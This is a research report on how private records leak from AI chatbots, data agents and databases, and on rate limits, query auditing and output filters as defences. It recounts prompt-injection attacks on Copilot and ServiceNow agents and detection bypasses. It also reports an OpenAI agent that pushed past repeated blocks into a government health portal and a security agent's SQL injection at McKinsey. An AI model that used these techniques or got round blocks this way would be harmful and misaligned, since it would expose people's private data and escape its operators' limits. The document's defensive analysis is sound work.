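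Anthropic published the results of its pilot with the three outside research groups in August 2026. In each study, staff reviewed the clusters beforehand and altered or removed 1.8% to 3.3% of the open-ended ones, including descriptions of how users had got around Claude's safeguards.

Anthropic also gave the clusters and its threat model to the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London, which had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits to try to identify users. Anthropic reports that the lab could not identify anybody or find any breach of the threat model. The lab did link one cluster to a popular open-source project, because the cluster's description repeated distinctive phrases from the software. Anthropic doesn't count this as a breach, since many unrelated people use the project. It still plans to raise its minimum cluster sizes substantially, make descriptions less likely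 to repeat distinctive wording, and test future releases itself using the lab's method.

The audit is good evidence that someone who only reads these clusters can't identify the users behind them. It is no evidence about CLIOPATRA, because the lab received finished clusters and could no longer add conversations to the sample. Annamalai and colleagues make this objection and also point out that outside researchers may know a study's design in advance. The pilot's dates support the second point, since the three groups began working with Anthropic in February 2026 and the sampled conversations date from April and May. A partner could therefore have known its own questions in time to plant conversations. Anthropic considers a malicious researcher in its threat model, but only as someone who might shape the study, not as someone who also plants conversations.

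The evidence is mixed on whether anyone could plant enough conversations. Annamalai and colleagues cite Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse to argue that malicious actors routinely send conversations to Claude in bulk. But Tamkin and colleagues report that another version of Clio, which Anthropic's safety staff use without the minimum sizes, found networks of automated accounts sending near-identical requests. Many similar medical messages from new accounts would be the kind of pattern it was built to find, although an attacker can vary the wording.

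Anthropic could answer much of this by writing conversations for invented users, planting them while a study is collecting data, and checking whether any of the users' secrets appear in the output.

### Other companies' systems

OpenAI, Microsoft and Google run similar analyses of how people use their assistants. Annamalai and colleagues compared the designs but did not attack them. Microsoft's system for health conversations is the closest to Clio. It scrubs the transcripts, has a model summarise them, and then forms and names clusters. One model does the grouping and the describing together, which might make the attack easier because an injected instruction could place the planted conversations directly in the target's cluster.

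OpenAI's system produces no free text about groups. After a filter removes personal details, five classifiers assign each conversation labels from fixed lists, the longest with 333 entries, and OpenAI publishes only results that cover at least 100 users. A prompt injection therefore can't make a published description name someone's disease. Planted accounts can still get around the 100-user minimum. If 99 of them share a rare combination of labels, a figure for that combination appears only when at least one real user has it too.

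Google's system, ATLAS, removes personal details, including health information, then summarises each conversation in two steps to assign it to categories. Annamalai and colleagues could not determine whether the second step produces free text, as Clio's does, or only fixed labels. If it produces free text, Google has to worry about an injected instruction that makes a summary reveal a disease. If it produces only fixed labels, the concern is planted accounts that push a small count over the threshold.

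## What has been seen in deployed systems?

Annamalai and colleagues attacked a copy of Clio, and the researchers who tested Databricks and BigQuery chose the databases themselves. Four cases made public in 2025 and 2026 involved systems in real use. Planted text could make assistants from Microsoft and ServiceNow reveal private data, a security company's agent broke into an AI platform at the consultancy McKinsey, and an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal.

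### One email to Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers a worker's questions by searching the emails and documents the worker can open. In January 2025 the security company Aim Labs told Microsoft that an outsider could extract this material by sending the worker one email, a flaw it named EchoLeak. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Microsoft finished fixing the flaw in May, and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June.

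In the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft's Copilot, an email carried a prompt injection. Copilot's search could fetch the email along with the worker's files, so the model received the attacker's text and the private data together. Willison (2025) describes EchoLeak as an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products. In that attack, the planted text gets the model to copy private data into a web address on the attacker's server, and the data leave when the user clicks the link, but EchoLeak needed no click. Reddy and Gujral explain in their case study, *EchoLeak*, that it also got past Microsoft's classifier for planted instructions and its filter for links.

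Microsoft rated the EchoLeak flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, as TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports. It also said that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

Willison argues that an attacker can use planted text to steal data from any system that combines private data, text from strangers and a way to send data out. But gradual extraction needs no planted text or hidden channel, because the attacker gets the data from the system's ordinary replies.

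### An administrator's rights at ServiceNow

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to handle support requests, known as tickets. When one of its AI agents can't do a task, it can recruit another. Aaron Costello, then head of security research at the company AppOmni, tested this with an account that could create tickets but not read other people's.

Costello wrote an instruction into the description of a new ticket. When an administrator had an agent categorise that ticket, the agent read the instruction and recruited a second agent with the power to edit records. The second agent copied the text of a restricted ticket into Costello's ticket, where the low-level account could read it. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

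The attack relied on the agents' permissions as well as the planted text. Unless a customer changes the setting, these agents act with the rights of the person who starts the task. This is the usual way to avoid the risks of a shared account, but it failed here because the administrator started the task while someone else had written the instruction. AppOmni recommends that a person approve each sensitive action and that companies put agents with different duties in separate teams, so that a harmless agent can't assign tasks to a powerful one.

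ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended. The Hacker News (2025) reported in November that the company had since updated its documentation to describe the risks more clearly. Customers can change every setting involved, but the settings that let agents find each other were on by default, and administrators often didn't know about them. MIT's AI Agent Index classes the finding as risk research, not an incident.

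### Fifteen attempts at McKinsey

Lilli is the internal AI platform that McKinsey's consultants use to search the firm's research and discuss their work. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the security company's AI agent broke into Lilli on 28 February 2026 without a password. The agent found public documentation for more than 200 endpoints, the addresses to which programs send requests to use the platform. Twenty-two of them required no login.

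One of these endpoints saved users' searches to the database. The software handled the values in each request safely but pasted their labels straight into its SQL, which left the endpoint open to SQL injection. Each failed attempt produced an error message that repeated the label and revealed a little more about the query around it. After fifteen attempts, the endpoint returned live data.

CodeWall says the agent gained full read and write access to the database within two hours. It says 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files and 57,000 user accounts were accessible. The database also held Lilli's standing instructions, so an attacker could have changed how the assistant behaved.

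McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) confirms a vulnerability and says the firm fixed it within hours. An investigation supported by an outside forensics company "identified no evidence that client data or client confidential information were accessed" by the researcher or any other unauthorised party.

The security commentator Kiledjian (2026), in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform*, finds the flaw credible but not the full extent of the claims. CodeWall published no screenshots or other proof of its totals, and did not clearly distinguish between data the agent could have reached, data it opened and data it took. Kiledjian also doubts the two-hour figure, because this kind of attack usually extracts data slowly. In the Financial Times' *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*, a person close to McKinsey said the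 files were stored separately and "never at risk", so the agent would have seen only their names. CodeWall was also advertising its product, and its founder, Paul Price, was its only employee.

Price told The Stack that McKinsey's staff had read and amended the blog post before publication. If so, the totals are less likely to be invented. The figure for messages is also plausible. CodeWall puts Lilli's use at more than 500,000 prompts a month, which from the start of 2023 would come to about 38 million messages, counting one reply to each prompt. But an agent can count the rows in a database without reading them. Most likely, the agent could reach most of what CodeWall lists and opened little of it. McKinsey's statement covers only client data, so it doesn't rule out that the agent saw some employees' details.

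No user had permission to send any of the agent's fifteen requests in the Lilli case, although the agent's small steps make it look like the closest match to gradual extraction. Those steps revealed the structure of one query, after which the agent could extract the data in bulk. Requiring a login on that endpoint and handling the labels properly would have prevented all of it.

### An AI agent as the intruder

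In the Australian case, the AI system was the intruder rather than the source of the data. At a press conference on 24 September, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access in June to a public portal for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026). OpenAI's researchers had asked an internal model to look into public spending on medicine. After repeated blocks, the agent tried other routes, reached non-public files and wrote files to the server.

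Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails tabled in parliament, adds that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models. The agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. This seems inconsistent with the deputy prime minister's earlier assurance, reported in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, that the agent's contacts with other government sites appeared entirely normal.

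OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records. The agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names.

The agent found a way to make the server run its instructions, rather than combining the permitted totals that the portal existed to supply. The case matters here because the agent was persistent. Nobody had asked it to attack anything, but it treated each refusal as an obstacle to work around. Gradual extraction can take hundreds of questions, and a person might get bored and stop long before that. This agent kept going, though a public model with its safeguards in place might have given up.

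### Rare, or unnoticed?

None of the four cases shows gradual extraction through permitted queries. The nearest public example is probably Cohen and Nissim's attack on the commercial product Diffix, but the vendor had invited such attacks. Four cases are too few to show that nobody has extracted records this way from an organisation that hadn't invited it.

Gradual extraction is probably rare. Attackers have had quicker methods. CodeWall says Lilli's database held 3.68 million document passages for the assistant to search. Extracting them through the chat window at ten passages per question would take at least 368,000 questions, whereas an attacker could reach all of them through the unprotected endpoint. Gradual extraction also requires an account, which may be in the attacker's name.

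These reasons apply mainly to large-scale copying. A curious colleague with an account could learn Hugo's diagnosis in a minute by asking two questions.

The other explanation is that gradual extraction happens and nobody notices. Even cruder intrusions can go undetected for a long time. The Australian agent left a test file on a government server, yet the agency that runs the portal learned of the breach only from an email that OpenAI sent 83 days later. OpenAI had found it only by going back over billions of evaluation and training runs. The inquiry will also ask why government systems missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). CodeWall says the flaw in Lilli had been live for more than two years without McKinsey's scanners finding it. Gradual extraction involves no break-in, so it leaves even less to find.

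Security researchers also have less reason to report it, because they look for flaws that a company can fix, and a database that correctly answers two permitted questions is working as designed. ServiceNow's response to Costello is an example of a vendor treating the reported behaviour as intended.

The lack of public cases is therefore weak evidence that such losses are rare. Suppose 50 organisations have lost records this way. If each had a 1% chance of noticing and saying so publicly, there would be a 61% chance (0.99 to the power of 50) that no case had come to light. If each had a 10% chance, that figure would fall to 0.5%. Nobody knows the real chance of detection, but it is probably close to zero for an attack on one person and higher for an attempt to copy a whole archive, which produces an unusual number of questions. Large-scale extraction has probably been rare so far, but nobody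 can say how often someone uses two or three answers to learn about one person.

### What logs could settle the question

A log of questions and replies isn't enough. Suppose the clinic keeps this one:

| Date | Account | Question | Patients covered | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Manager | How many patients have diabetes? | 7 | 2 |
| 1 April | Manager | How many patients have diabetes? | 8: the same seven and Hugo | 3 |
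| 12 April | Nurse | How many patients have diabetes? | 8 | 3 |
| 19 April | Nurse | How many patients aged 70 or under have diabetes? | 7: all but Hugo | 2 |

The four questions look ordinary without the fourth column, but a program can use it to find every pair of answers whose groups differ by one person. Here it would flag the manager's pair and the nurse's pair, both of which reveal Hugo's diagnosis. Reviewers can use the log to count how often someone's record was exposed, but a single pair doesn't show whether anyone meant to expose it. The manager, for example, was only preparing a monthly report.

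Such a count would still help separate the two explanations. If a year of logs contained almost no exposing pairs, this kind of extraction would be rare at that clinic. If it contained many more pairs than routine reports could explain, or if one account had isolated many patients, the clinic would have reason to suspect an attack. Trackers combine more than two answers, so to catch them the program would also have to treat each answer as an equation, as the census researchers did, and check which patients' values the equations determine.

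For this to work, the log must record who asked each question, even when everyone shares one database account, and link each person's sessions over months. For a chatbot, it must also list the documents retrieved for each question. The operator can then calculate how much of the archive each user has covered.

AppOmni, which sells monitoring software, advises companies to compare an agent's original task with the tools it went on to use. This comparison could have exposed the ServiceNow attack, in which a request to categorise a ticket led to edits of other records. The comparison would miss the nurse's questions, which use the same tool as everyone else's.

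Detailed logs are also a target. Stored chat messages were the largest item on CodeWall's list, and CodeWall says Lilli kept them as plain text. The clinic could log coded patient identifiers instead of names and diagnoses, and store the key that links them to patients elsewhere.

If the clinic searches its logs and finds no extraction attempts, that is weak evidence until it knows how often its search catches them. To find out, it could ask a few trusted employees to extract the records of invented patients over several weeks, without telling the people who review the logs. If the reviewers find nine of ten staged attempts and no real ones, real attempts are probably rare, but if they find only one of ten, they could easily have missed real ones too.

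## Do rate limits and query budgets stop gradual extraction?

The clinic could limit how many questions each person may ask instead of searching its logs afterwards. A rate limit caps the number of questions per minute or per day, then resets. A query budget is a total that doesn't reset, and it can count either questions or how much the answers disclose. These limits slow an attacker down, so their value depends on how many questions the attacker needs.

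### How many questions each goal takes

Suppose an archive holds 10,000 letters and the chatbot fetches five per question. Copying the whole archive would take 2,000 questions if no letter came up twice, and more otherwise. If each question fetched five letters at random, 2,000 questions would reach about 63% of the archive, and reaching 90% would take about 4,600. Real searches overlap more than random ones, so they would need even more questions.

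Learning Hugo's diagnosis takes two questions. The table compares several goals under a loose limit of 10 questions a minute and a strict limit of 20 a day.

| Goal | Questions needed | At 10 a minute | At 20 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn one diagnosis by subtracting two totals | 2 | Under a minute | First day |
| Check whether an archive holds a known letter | 5 | Under a minute | First day |
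| Copy half of a 1,000-document archive with SNAPRAG | 208–997 | 21–100 minutes | 11–50 days |
| Copy 10,000 letters, five per answer, no overlap | 2,000 | 3 hours 20 minutes | 100 days |
| Reconstruct 10,000 diagnoses from totals that are off by up to four | About 14,000 | 23 hours | 700 days |

The strict limit makes the last two attacks impractical for a single account, while the loose one barely delays them. Neither limit protects Hugo. To protect him, the clinic would have to allow each person only one question ever, and even that would fail against Grace, who knows her own diagnosis and so needs only the total for X3.

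### What tests of limits have found

Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested a rate limit directly in *Graphs Don't Stay Secret*. They attacked a chatbot that stores its archive as a network of people and things joined by labelled links, such as "Hugo takes insulin". The attacker knows a name and tries to recover every link attached to it. The researchers scored the result with F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if the attacker finds most of the true links and invents few false ones.

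Researchers built a network from 5,000 Enron emails and allowed up to ten attack questions about each of 50 targets. The system accepted at most ten questions a minute and blocked any question whose wording closely matched another within a window of five. The attacker stayed under the rate limit and mixed in ordinary questions to avoid the similarity check. The attack scored 65.2, compared with 66.1 without any defence. In a separate test, it scored 63.2 with only three questions per target.

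The limit hardly constrained this attack, which could finish with a target in a minute or two. The test is therefore good evidence that a typical rate limit doesn't protect an individual, but it provides little evidence about whether a daily cap would stop someone from copying a whole archive. Even with a cap of 20 questions a day, an attacker who asks three about each target could profile six people daily.

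Attack studies with a fixed number of questions show how much a lifetime cap would limit extraction. With a cap of 200 questions, RAGCrawler would still have reached half of the consumer health archive.

Limits on conversation length also tend to take effect too late. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) followed 970 exchanges in systems of cooperating agents for up to 20 turns and recorded when each protected value first leaked. Of 311 first leaks through the agents' behaviour, 188 came in the second or third turn. Only 69 came after the tenth, so stopping every conversation at ten turns would have prevented at most 22% of them. These were conversations among agents, but an attacker who copies an archive gains much more from later questions.

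Instead of setting a fixed limit, an operator can try to detect extraction. CanaryRAG, a detector described in *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (2026), caught 98% to 99% of extraction attempts when the attacker didn't try to evade it, with few false alarms. It watches for document text being extracted from a chatbot, and someone who asks for two totals about Hugo isn't extracting document text.

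The evidence on limits is thinner for data agents. Wang and colleagues cite the lack of query budgets as one reason their reconstruction attacks worked, but they did not repeat the attacks with a budget in place.

### What the limit counts

A limit also needs to specify what it counts. Suppose the receptionist asks once a day for 20 working days how many patients have diabetes, and the nurse asks the two questions that expose Hugo. The manager asks a data agent to show how diabetes varies with age in as much detail as possible, and the agent counts the diabetes cases up to each patient's age.

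| User | Messages | Database queries | Rows returned | Distinct records read | Diagnoses exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receptionist | 20 | 20 | 20 | 8 | 0 |
| Nurse | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| Manager | 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

A limit on messages would stop the receptionist but not the manager, whose single request exposed everyone. Wang and colleagues describe agents that keep adding queries to one request with no rule for when to stop. A limit on database queries would catch some of this, but the agent could write one query that returns all eight counts. Counting returned rows would account for that query, but the receptionist would still have a higher count than the manager. Counting distinct records doesn't help here because every clinic-wide total reads all eight records.

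Limits on chatbot messages have the same problem. Yao and colleagues count each question as one unit of the attacker's budget, however much it retrieves, because services commonly bill per request. The attacker therefore gains by making each question retrieve as much new material as possible. Some chatbots also rewrite a question in several ways and search for each version, so one message triggers several searches.

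For an archive, limiting the number of distinct documents each account can draw on works much better than limiting queries. An ordinary user working on one problem keeps fetching the same few letters, while someone copying the archive must keep reaching new ones. If each account could draw on 200 different letters a month, copying 10,000 through one account would take 50 months. The limit works even when the questions contain no suspicious wording, because the software counts the letters it fetches. However, it would hinder a researcher who reads widely, and it would not stop someone from extracting one particular letter.

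*PlanTwin* (2026), a design for agents that rely on a cloud model for planning, keeps a separate running total for each object. Every field has a weight that reflects how much it helps to identify the object, and the system blocks any release that would push the total past a threshold. Suppose the clinic gives an age or a postcode a weight of 1 and a diagnosis a weight of 3, with a threshold of 4 per patient. If the system has already released Hugo's age and postcode, his diagnosis would bring the total to 5, so the system withholds it. Repeating his age adds nothing to the total.

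But the nurse's two totals release no field from Hugo's record, so a count of released fields would not include them. *PlanTwin* presents its rule as a practical limit, not a full guarantee, and suggests measuring how much each answer reduces uncertainty about the object. That would catch the nurse's queries, but the clinic would have to calculate what each combination of answers implies.

The operator must also decide whether refused questions count toward the limit. If they don't, an attacker can try different wordings until one works without using up the budget. Coşğun and colleagues counted them when they tested the SNAPRAG attack on chatbots with a moderation model. On the chatbot that blocked 41% of the attack's questions, SNAPRAG still copied 51% of the archive within its 2,000 questions, compared with 69% when nothing was blocked.

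### Several accounts and a shared allowance

Per-user limits are weaker when an attacker has several accounts or works with someone else. If the nurse asks for the total and a friend at reception asks for the total up to age 70, neither exceeds a limit of one question. Extra accounts also speed up larger attacks. At 20 questions a day per account, 2,000 questions take 100 days from one account but ten days from ten. Extra accounts are harder to get when each must be tied to employment or a verified identity rather than only an email address, but this doesn't stop colleagues from sharing answers.

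A limit for the whole service counts colluding users together. Suppose a clinic's 50 staff ask about 500 questions a day in total, and the service stops answering after 600. An attacker then can't copy a large archive quickly, however many accounts they have. But a hostile user with a script could send 600 questions early in the day and lock everyone else out until the next day. If the allowance never refills, the lockout is permanent. Adding a limit per user means the attacker needs more accounts to do this, although at 20 questions each, 30 accounts would be enough.

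Data agents make it easier to exhaust a system's resources because one message can use so many tokens or so much computing time. Wang and colleagues tried requests designed to waste resources without breaking any policy, and counted an attempt as successful if it used more than five times the tokens or time of a comparable ordinary request. Requests that trapped the agent in repetitive searches succeeded in 80% of attempts on Databricks and none on BigQuery. On the open-source agent LAMBDA, successful requests for computationally heavy queries took on average 46 times as long as ordinary ones. In one case the agent tried to pair every row of one 13.8-million-row table with every row of another, and stopped responding for 30 minutes.

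The strictest limits also restrict the wrong people. An epidemiologist may need 300 questions in a week to study missed appointments, while the nurse needs two. The clinic can give the epidemiologist a larger allowance after checking the project, but then it has to judge that person correctly. Small per-user limits suit services such as customer support, where most people ask a few questions, but they suit research poorly.

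### Refusing the question that would complete the set

Query auditing checks what the answers reveal together, regardless of how many questions were asked. An online auditor combines each new answer with all earlier ones before releasing it, and refuses if the combination would disclose a protected record. *A Survey of Query Auditing Techniques for Data Privacy* (Nabar, Kenthapadi and colleagues, 2008) distinguishes this from retroactive auditing, which checks whether past answers have already disclosed one. A program that searches the clinic's log for pairs of answers that together expose a record is a simple retroactive auditor.

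The auditor has to do more than compare pairs of queries. Suppose it has already answered that exactly one of Elsa, Farid and Grace has diabetes, and exactly one of Farid and Hugo. Somebody then asks about Grace and Hugo, and the answer is again one. Only one combination fits these three totals, because each diagnosis is either 0 or 1. Many would fit if a diagnosis could be any number. Farid and Grace must have the same diagnosis, because each makes a total of one with Hugo. They can't both have diabetes, or the first total would be at least two. So neither has it, and both Elsa and Hugo do. This example adapts one that Shmatikov's lecture slides, *Query Auditing*, use to show that an auditor must know which values are possible.

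### When the refusal gives the answer away

Suppose the clinic forbids any answer that identifies a patient as having diabetes, and installs an auditor to enforce this. The attacker asks how many patients have diabetes and gets three. The attacker then asks how many patients aged 70 or under have it. The true answer is two, which would reveal that Hugo has diabetes, so the auditor refuses.

If Hugo didn't have diabetes, the true answer would have been three. That answer would have identified nobody as having it, so the auditor would have given it. The attacker can therefore work out from the refusal that Hugo has diabetes.

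If the clinic also protected negative diagnoses, the auditor would refuse this second question in either case, and the refusal would reveal nothing. But refusing other questions can still reveal secrets. In another of the slides' examples, which Shmatikov credits to Kobbi Nissim, three secret numbers add up to 15 and the attacker asks for the largest. If the largest were more than 5, the answer wouldn't determine any of the three numbers, so the auditor would give it. A refusal therefore means that the largest is exactly 5, so all three are 5.

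Kenthapadi's thesis, *Models and Algorithms for Data Privacy*, reports that earlier work had overlooked this and that an attacker could use some of the proposed auditors to expose a large fraction of the people in the data.

*Simulatable auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005) removed the leak by having the auditor decide without looking at the true answer. The auditor uses only the earlier questions and answers and the wording of the new question, all of which the attacker already has. In the example with three numbers, a simulatable auditor considers every set of numbers that adds up to 15. For one of these sets, giving the largest number would disclose all three, so the auditor refuses whatever the real numbers are. The attacker could have run the same check and predicted the refusal, so the refusal reveals nothing new.

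### What safe refusals cost

A simulatable auditor must refuse some questions whose true answers would be harmless. For yes-or-no data, a strict version refuses nearly everything. With eight patients, for example, it must refuse even a first question like "How many patients have diabetes?" because the answer could be zero or eight, and either would reveal every diagnosis.

The thesis also describes a probabilistic notion of disclosure that can avoid this problem. Suppose the auditor refuses only when disclosure is reasonably likely, and assumes that each patient independently has a 10% chance of diabetes. A total for eight patients would be zero 43% of the time, revealing that none of them has diabetes, so the auditor refuses to give it. A total for 200 patients would be zero less than once in a billion times, so the auditor can answer. This kind of auditing is more useful in a large hospital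 than in a small clinic. It also depends on the assumed probabilities, and an attacker who knows more than the auditor assumes can still learn something.

Another approach is to let refusals leak information but keep track of what they reveal. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* derives the information in each refusal and includes it in the check on every later question, which requires solving a series of optimisation problems. Heavy computation is a general difficulty, and *An Efficient Online Auditing Approach to Limit Private Data Disclosure* describes existing online methods as needing a lot of time and memory, especially when they must handle arbitrary totals.

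To stop colluding users, the auditor also has to treat all users as one person. The answers it can give then depend on what anyone has already asked. If it has given out the total for patients aged 70 or under, it must refuse everyone the total for the whole clinic, because the difference would expose Hugo. A hostile user could ask for the smaller total on the first day and permanently deny the manager the number the clinic most needs. This takes one ordinary question, unlike using up a daily allowance with a script.

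The auditor would also have to refuse one of the manager's two monthly reports, since Hugo was the only patient who joined between them.

Auditing fits chatbots poorly because an auditor can check a total as an equation, but a paraphrase of Hugo's letter doesn't specify exactly which facts a reader can infer from it. Side knowledge is a problem even with totals, because an auditor that assumes users know nothing about the patients could give Grace the total for X3.

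## Do output filters, refusals and monitoring stop it?

An auditor can check a total as an equation, but most chatbot replies can't be written as equations, so operators usually rely on looser controls. Software can delete identifying details from an answer before the user receives it. The operator can also instruct the model to withhold certain things, have a classifier reject suspicious questions, or have a monitor judge each user's session as a whole. The table applies each control to the nurse's two questions about how many patients have diabetes and how many aged 70 or under have it.

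| Control | What it examines | Why the nurse's questions can get through |
|---|---|---|
| Removing identifiers | The text of one answer | "Three" and "two" contain no name, age or address |
| Instructing the model to withhold | The model's context: its instructions, the question, the fetched data and earlier turns | Neither total breaks a rule against revealing a diagnosis, and the model may not work out what they imply together |
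| Classifying questions | The wording of one question | An honest manager would ask both questions |
| Judging the session | Every question and answer the operator can link to one user | A colleague may ask the second question |

### Removing identifiers

A filter that deletes names and phone numbers from a chatbot's replies has the same flaw as early, failed attempts to anonymise data sets. *Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2025) recounts that those attempts removed direct identifiers but ignored what outsiders could learn by combining sources.

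Vaguer wording doesn't help much either. Qi and colleagues tested VAGUE-GATE, software that finds sensitive details in the fetched passages and paraphrases them before the model reads them. It gave only moderate protection because it left the surrounding text, and so most of the meaning, in place. A version of Hugo's letter without his name or the word diabetes might still describe a 76-year-old man who started insulin in May.

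A filter for personal details also misses information about the database itself. Lahjouji and Colaco point out that an agent can reveal table and column names in the queries it writes or in error messages. These names do not identify anyone, but an attacker can learn from them what the clinic records and therefore what to ask about.

Another kind of output filter blocks replies that are too similar to the fetched documents. He et al. tested two such detectors, one for shared wording and one for closeness of meaning. They had the model write its copy with a trivial change that they could reverse afterwards. The detectors caught none of the copies from any of the four models, and the share of the archive extracted in the first 100 questions changed by at most three percentage points.

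Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues had already proved in *LLM Censorship* (2023) that such evasion is possible in principle. If a user can ask the model to write its answer in any reversible code, and the filter can't know which one, then any harmless-looking text could be an encoded forbidden text. A filter that must also block encoded versions has to block everything or nothing.

The proof describes the worst case, and a real filter can still catch clumsy disguises. An operator can also avoid the problem by allowing only answers from an approved list, although this makes the system much less useful. But a clinic that returns only whole numbers already restricts its answers this way, and the nurse's two totals still expose Hugo.

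### Four defences for document archives

Studies of chatbot defences used to be hard to compare because each used its own archive, models and measures. Qi and colleagues ran six attacks against four defences under the same conditions and presented the results at the data-mining conference KDD in August 2026. Their archives held medical consultations, Enron emails, text about Harry Potter and facts about Pokémon. The chatbots ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B.

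The attacks differ in how they steer the search:

- **Random text** uses random sentences written by a language model.
- **Random tokens** strings together random fragments of words.
- **Random embeddings** builds questions whose embeddings match those of sentences from Wikipedia.
- **DGEA** builds questions whose embeddings are as far as possible from everything extracted so far.
- **CopyBreak**, a later version of RAG-Thief, alternates between exploring new areas and requesting the text around a passage it already has.
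- **IKEA** asks ordinary questions.

All except IKEA also send a command to repeat the fetched text.

The first defence is a relevance threshold. The software drops any passage whose similarity to the question falls below a minimum, even if it is among the best matches. For each attack, the table shows distinct documents fetched as a percentage of all passages fetched, averaged over the four archives.

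| Attack | No defence | With threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Random text | 11.7% | 6.0% |
| Random tokens | 20.3% | 11.2% |
| Random embeddings | 56.9% | 28.7% |
| DGEA | 60.9% | 24.0% |
| CopyBreak | 26.5% | 22.4% |
| IKEA | 24.5% | 31.3% |

The threshold roughly halved the effectiveness of the four attacks whose questions don't resemble real ones. It barely affected CopyBreak, and IKEA did better with it. IKEA moves away from topics that produce no useful reply, so the threshold may have helped it drop those topics sooner.

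A stricter threshold stops more attacks but also blocks ordinary users. When Qi and colleagues raised the minimum similarity to 0.5 or 0.7, nearly every attack retrieved almost nothing, but the chatbot also found far fewer of the documents needed to answer ordinary questions. In the medical archive, questions from the IKEA and CopyBreak attacks typically scored about 0.4, so a threshold that blocks them will also block many loosely worded questions from patients.

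He et al. found a worse trade-off against their own attack, SECRET, which bases many of its questions on documents it has already extracted. With a threshold that removed about half of the relevant documents, SECRET still extracted 24.6% of the archive in 100 questions.

The second defence is a system instruction that forbids the model to reveal raw or private text. It reduced copying by most of the attacks but had little effect on IKEA, which does not involve asking for a copy. Attacks that gave the model detailed instructions worked best, while a blunt order to ignore earlier instructions worked worst because it often triggered the models' own safeguards. When He and colleagues tried four defensive instructions against SECRET, the chatbot refused at most 1% of the attack's questions. The share extracted in 100 questions stayed between 28.5% and 31.3%, compared with 28.6% without any defensive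 instruction.

The third defence, a forced summary, tells the model to summarise the fetched documents and include only what the question needs. It reduced copying by every attack. In an archive of Vietnamese medical questions, the overlap in wording between the replies and the fetched text fell from 100% to 4% for random tokens and from 99% to 13% for DGEA. The reduction was smaller in a Chinese archive, where the overlap fell from 61% to 36% for random tokens and from 53% to 21% for DGEA.

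Measuring shared wording overstates how well summarising documents protects them, because a summary changes the wording. When He and colleagues had a second model summarise the documents before the chatbot read them, verbatim copying fell from 45.5% of the archive to zero. But the extracted text still scored 0.91 for closeness in meaning to the originals, where 1 means identical. Embedding software can give two contradictory sentences a high score, so this doesn't prove that every diagnosis survived, but it does show that the absence of copied text is poor evidence of privacy.

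The summaries also made the chatbot much less useful. GPT-5.4 judged the summary-based chatbot's answers to ordinary questions better than the unprotected chatbot's only 19.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the answers were equally good. Rephrasing the documents instead of summarizing them raised that rate to 37.1%, but the attack still copied 36.7% of the archive.

The fourth defence is a question classifier, a language model that rejects questions it judges to be extraction attempts. It blocked most questions from the five attacks that include a command but failed against IKEA. In tests by He and colleagues, DataSentinel, a classifier that detects prompt injection, caught SECRET's commands for GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash but missed those for DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It also wrongly flagged 96.1% of a public collection of elaborate but harmless prompts.

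Qi and colleagues also studied SAGE, which rewrites the whole archive before anyone can search it. On the Harry Potter and Pokémon archives, it worked better than the system instruction or the forced summary, but the average score for closeness in meaning was still 53 out of 100. They estimated that it would take more than ten days and $217 to rewrite 112,000 medical consultations, and about $6,100 to rewrite 517,000 Enron emails. They consider this impractical for large archives, but at the medical rate, rewriting 10,000 letters would cost about $20. For a small clinic, the accuracy of the rewritten letters is therefore a bigger concern than the price.

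Qi and colleagues conclude that no single defence gives complete protection, and they leave combining defences to future work. Most of the models in these tests date from 2024 or early 2025, but newer models aren't reliably safer, as GPT-5.1's results in the LeakDojo tests showed.

### Can a model recognise a dangerous combination?

For data agents, the danger often comes from several queries combined, so a model guarding a database has to consider the earlier questions too. *SAFENLIDB* trained models to do this and tested them on ShieldSQL, a set of 540 short sessions. In each session, the model receives the database's table and column names, a privacy rule, the earlier questions with their SQL, and a new question. It must decide whether answering the new question would break the rule. Judging by the scores, 292 sessions were attacks of nine kinds and 248 were harmless.

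The training used 28,883 invented sessions, each with written reasoning about privacy and the correct SQL. The model then produced several responses to the same session, and further training steered it toward those that got both the privacy decision and the SQL right. The table compares the resulting model, based on Llama 3 8B, with GPT-4o without this training.

| Type of session | GPT-4o | Trained 8B model |
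|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 86.7% | 97.8% |
| Prompt injection | 57.6% | 81.8% |
| Attention redirection | 41.7% | 63.9% |
| Extreme values | 93.3% | 96.7% |
| Complementary groups | 92.0% | 96.0% |
| Progressive narrowing | 96.0% | 96.0% |
| Brute-force enumeration | 61.9% | 71.4% |
| Boundary probing | 63.4% | 95.1% |
| Combined aggregates | 50.0% | 80.0% |
| Harmless sessions answered | 90.7% | 84.3% |
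| All sessions | 79.1% | 84.6% |

GPT-4o did well on extreme values, complementary groups and progressive narrowing, which database permissions can already block. It did much worse on boundary probing and combined aggregates, where the clinic would need it most because permissions can't block them.

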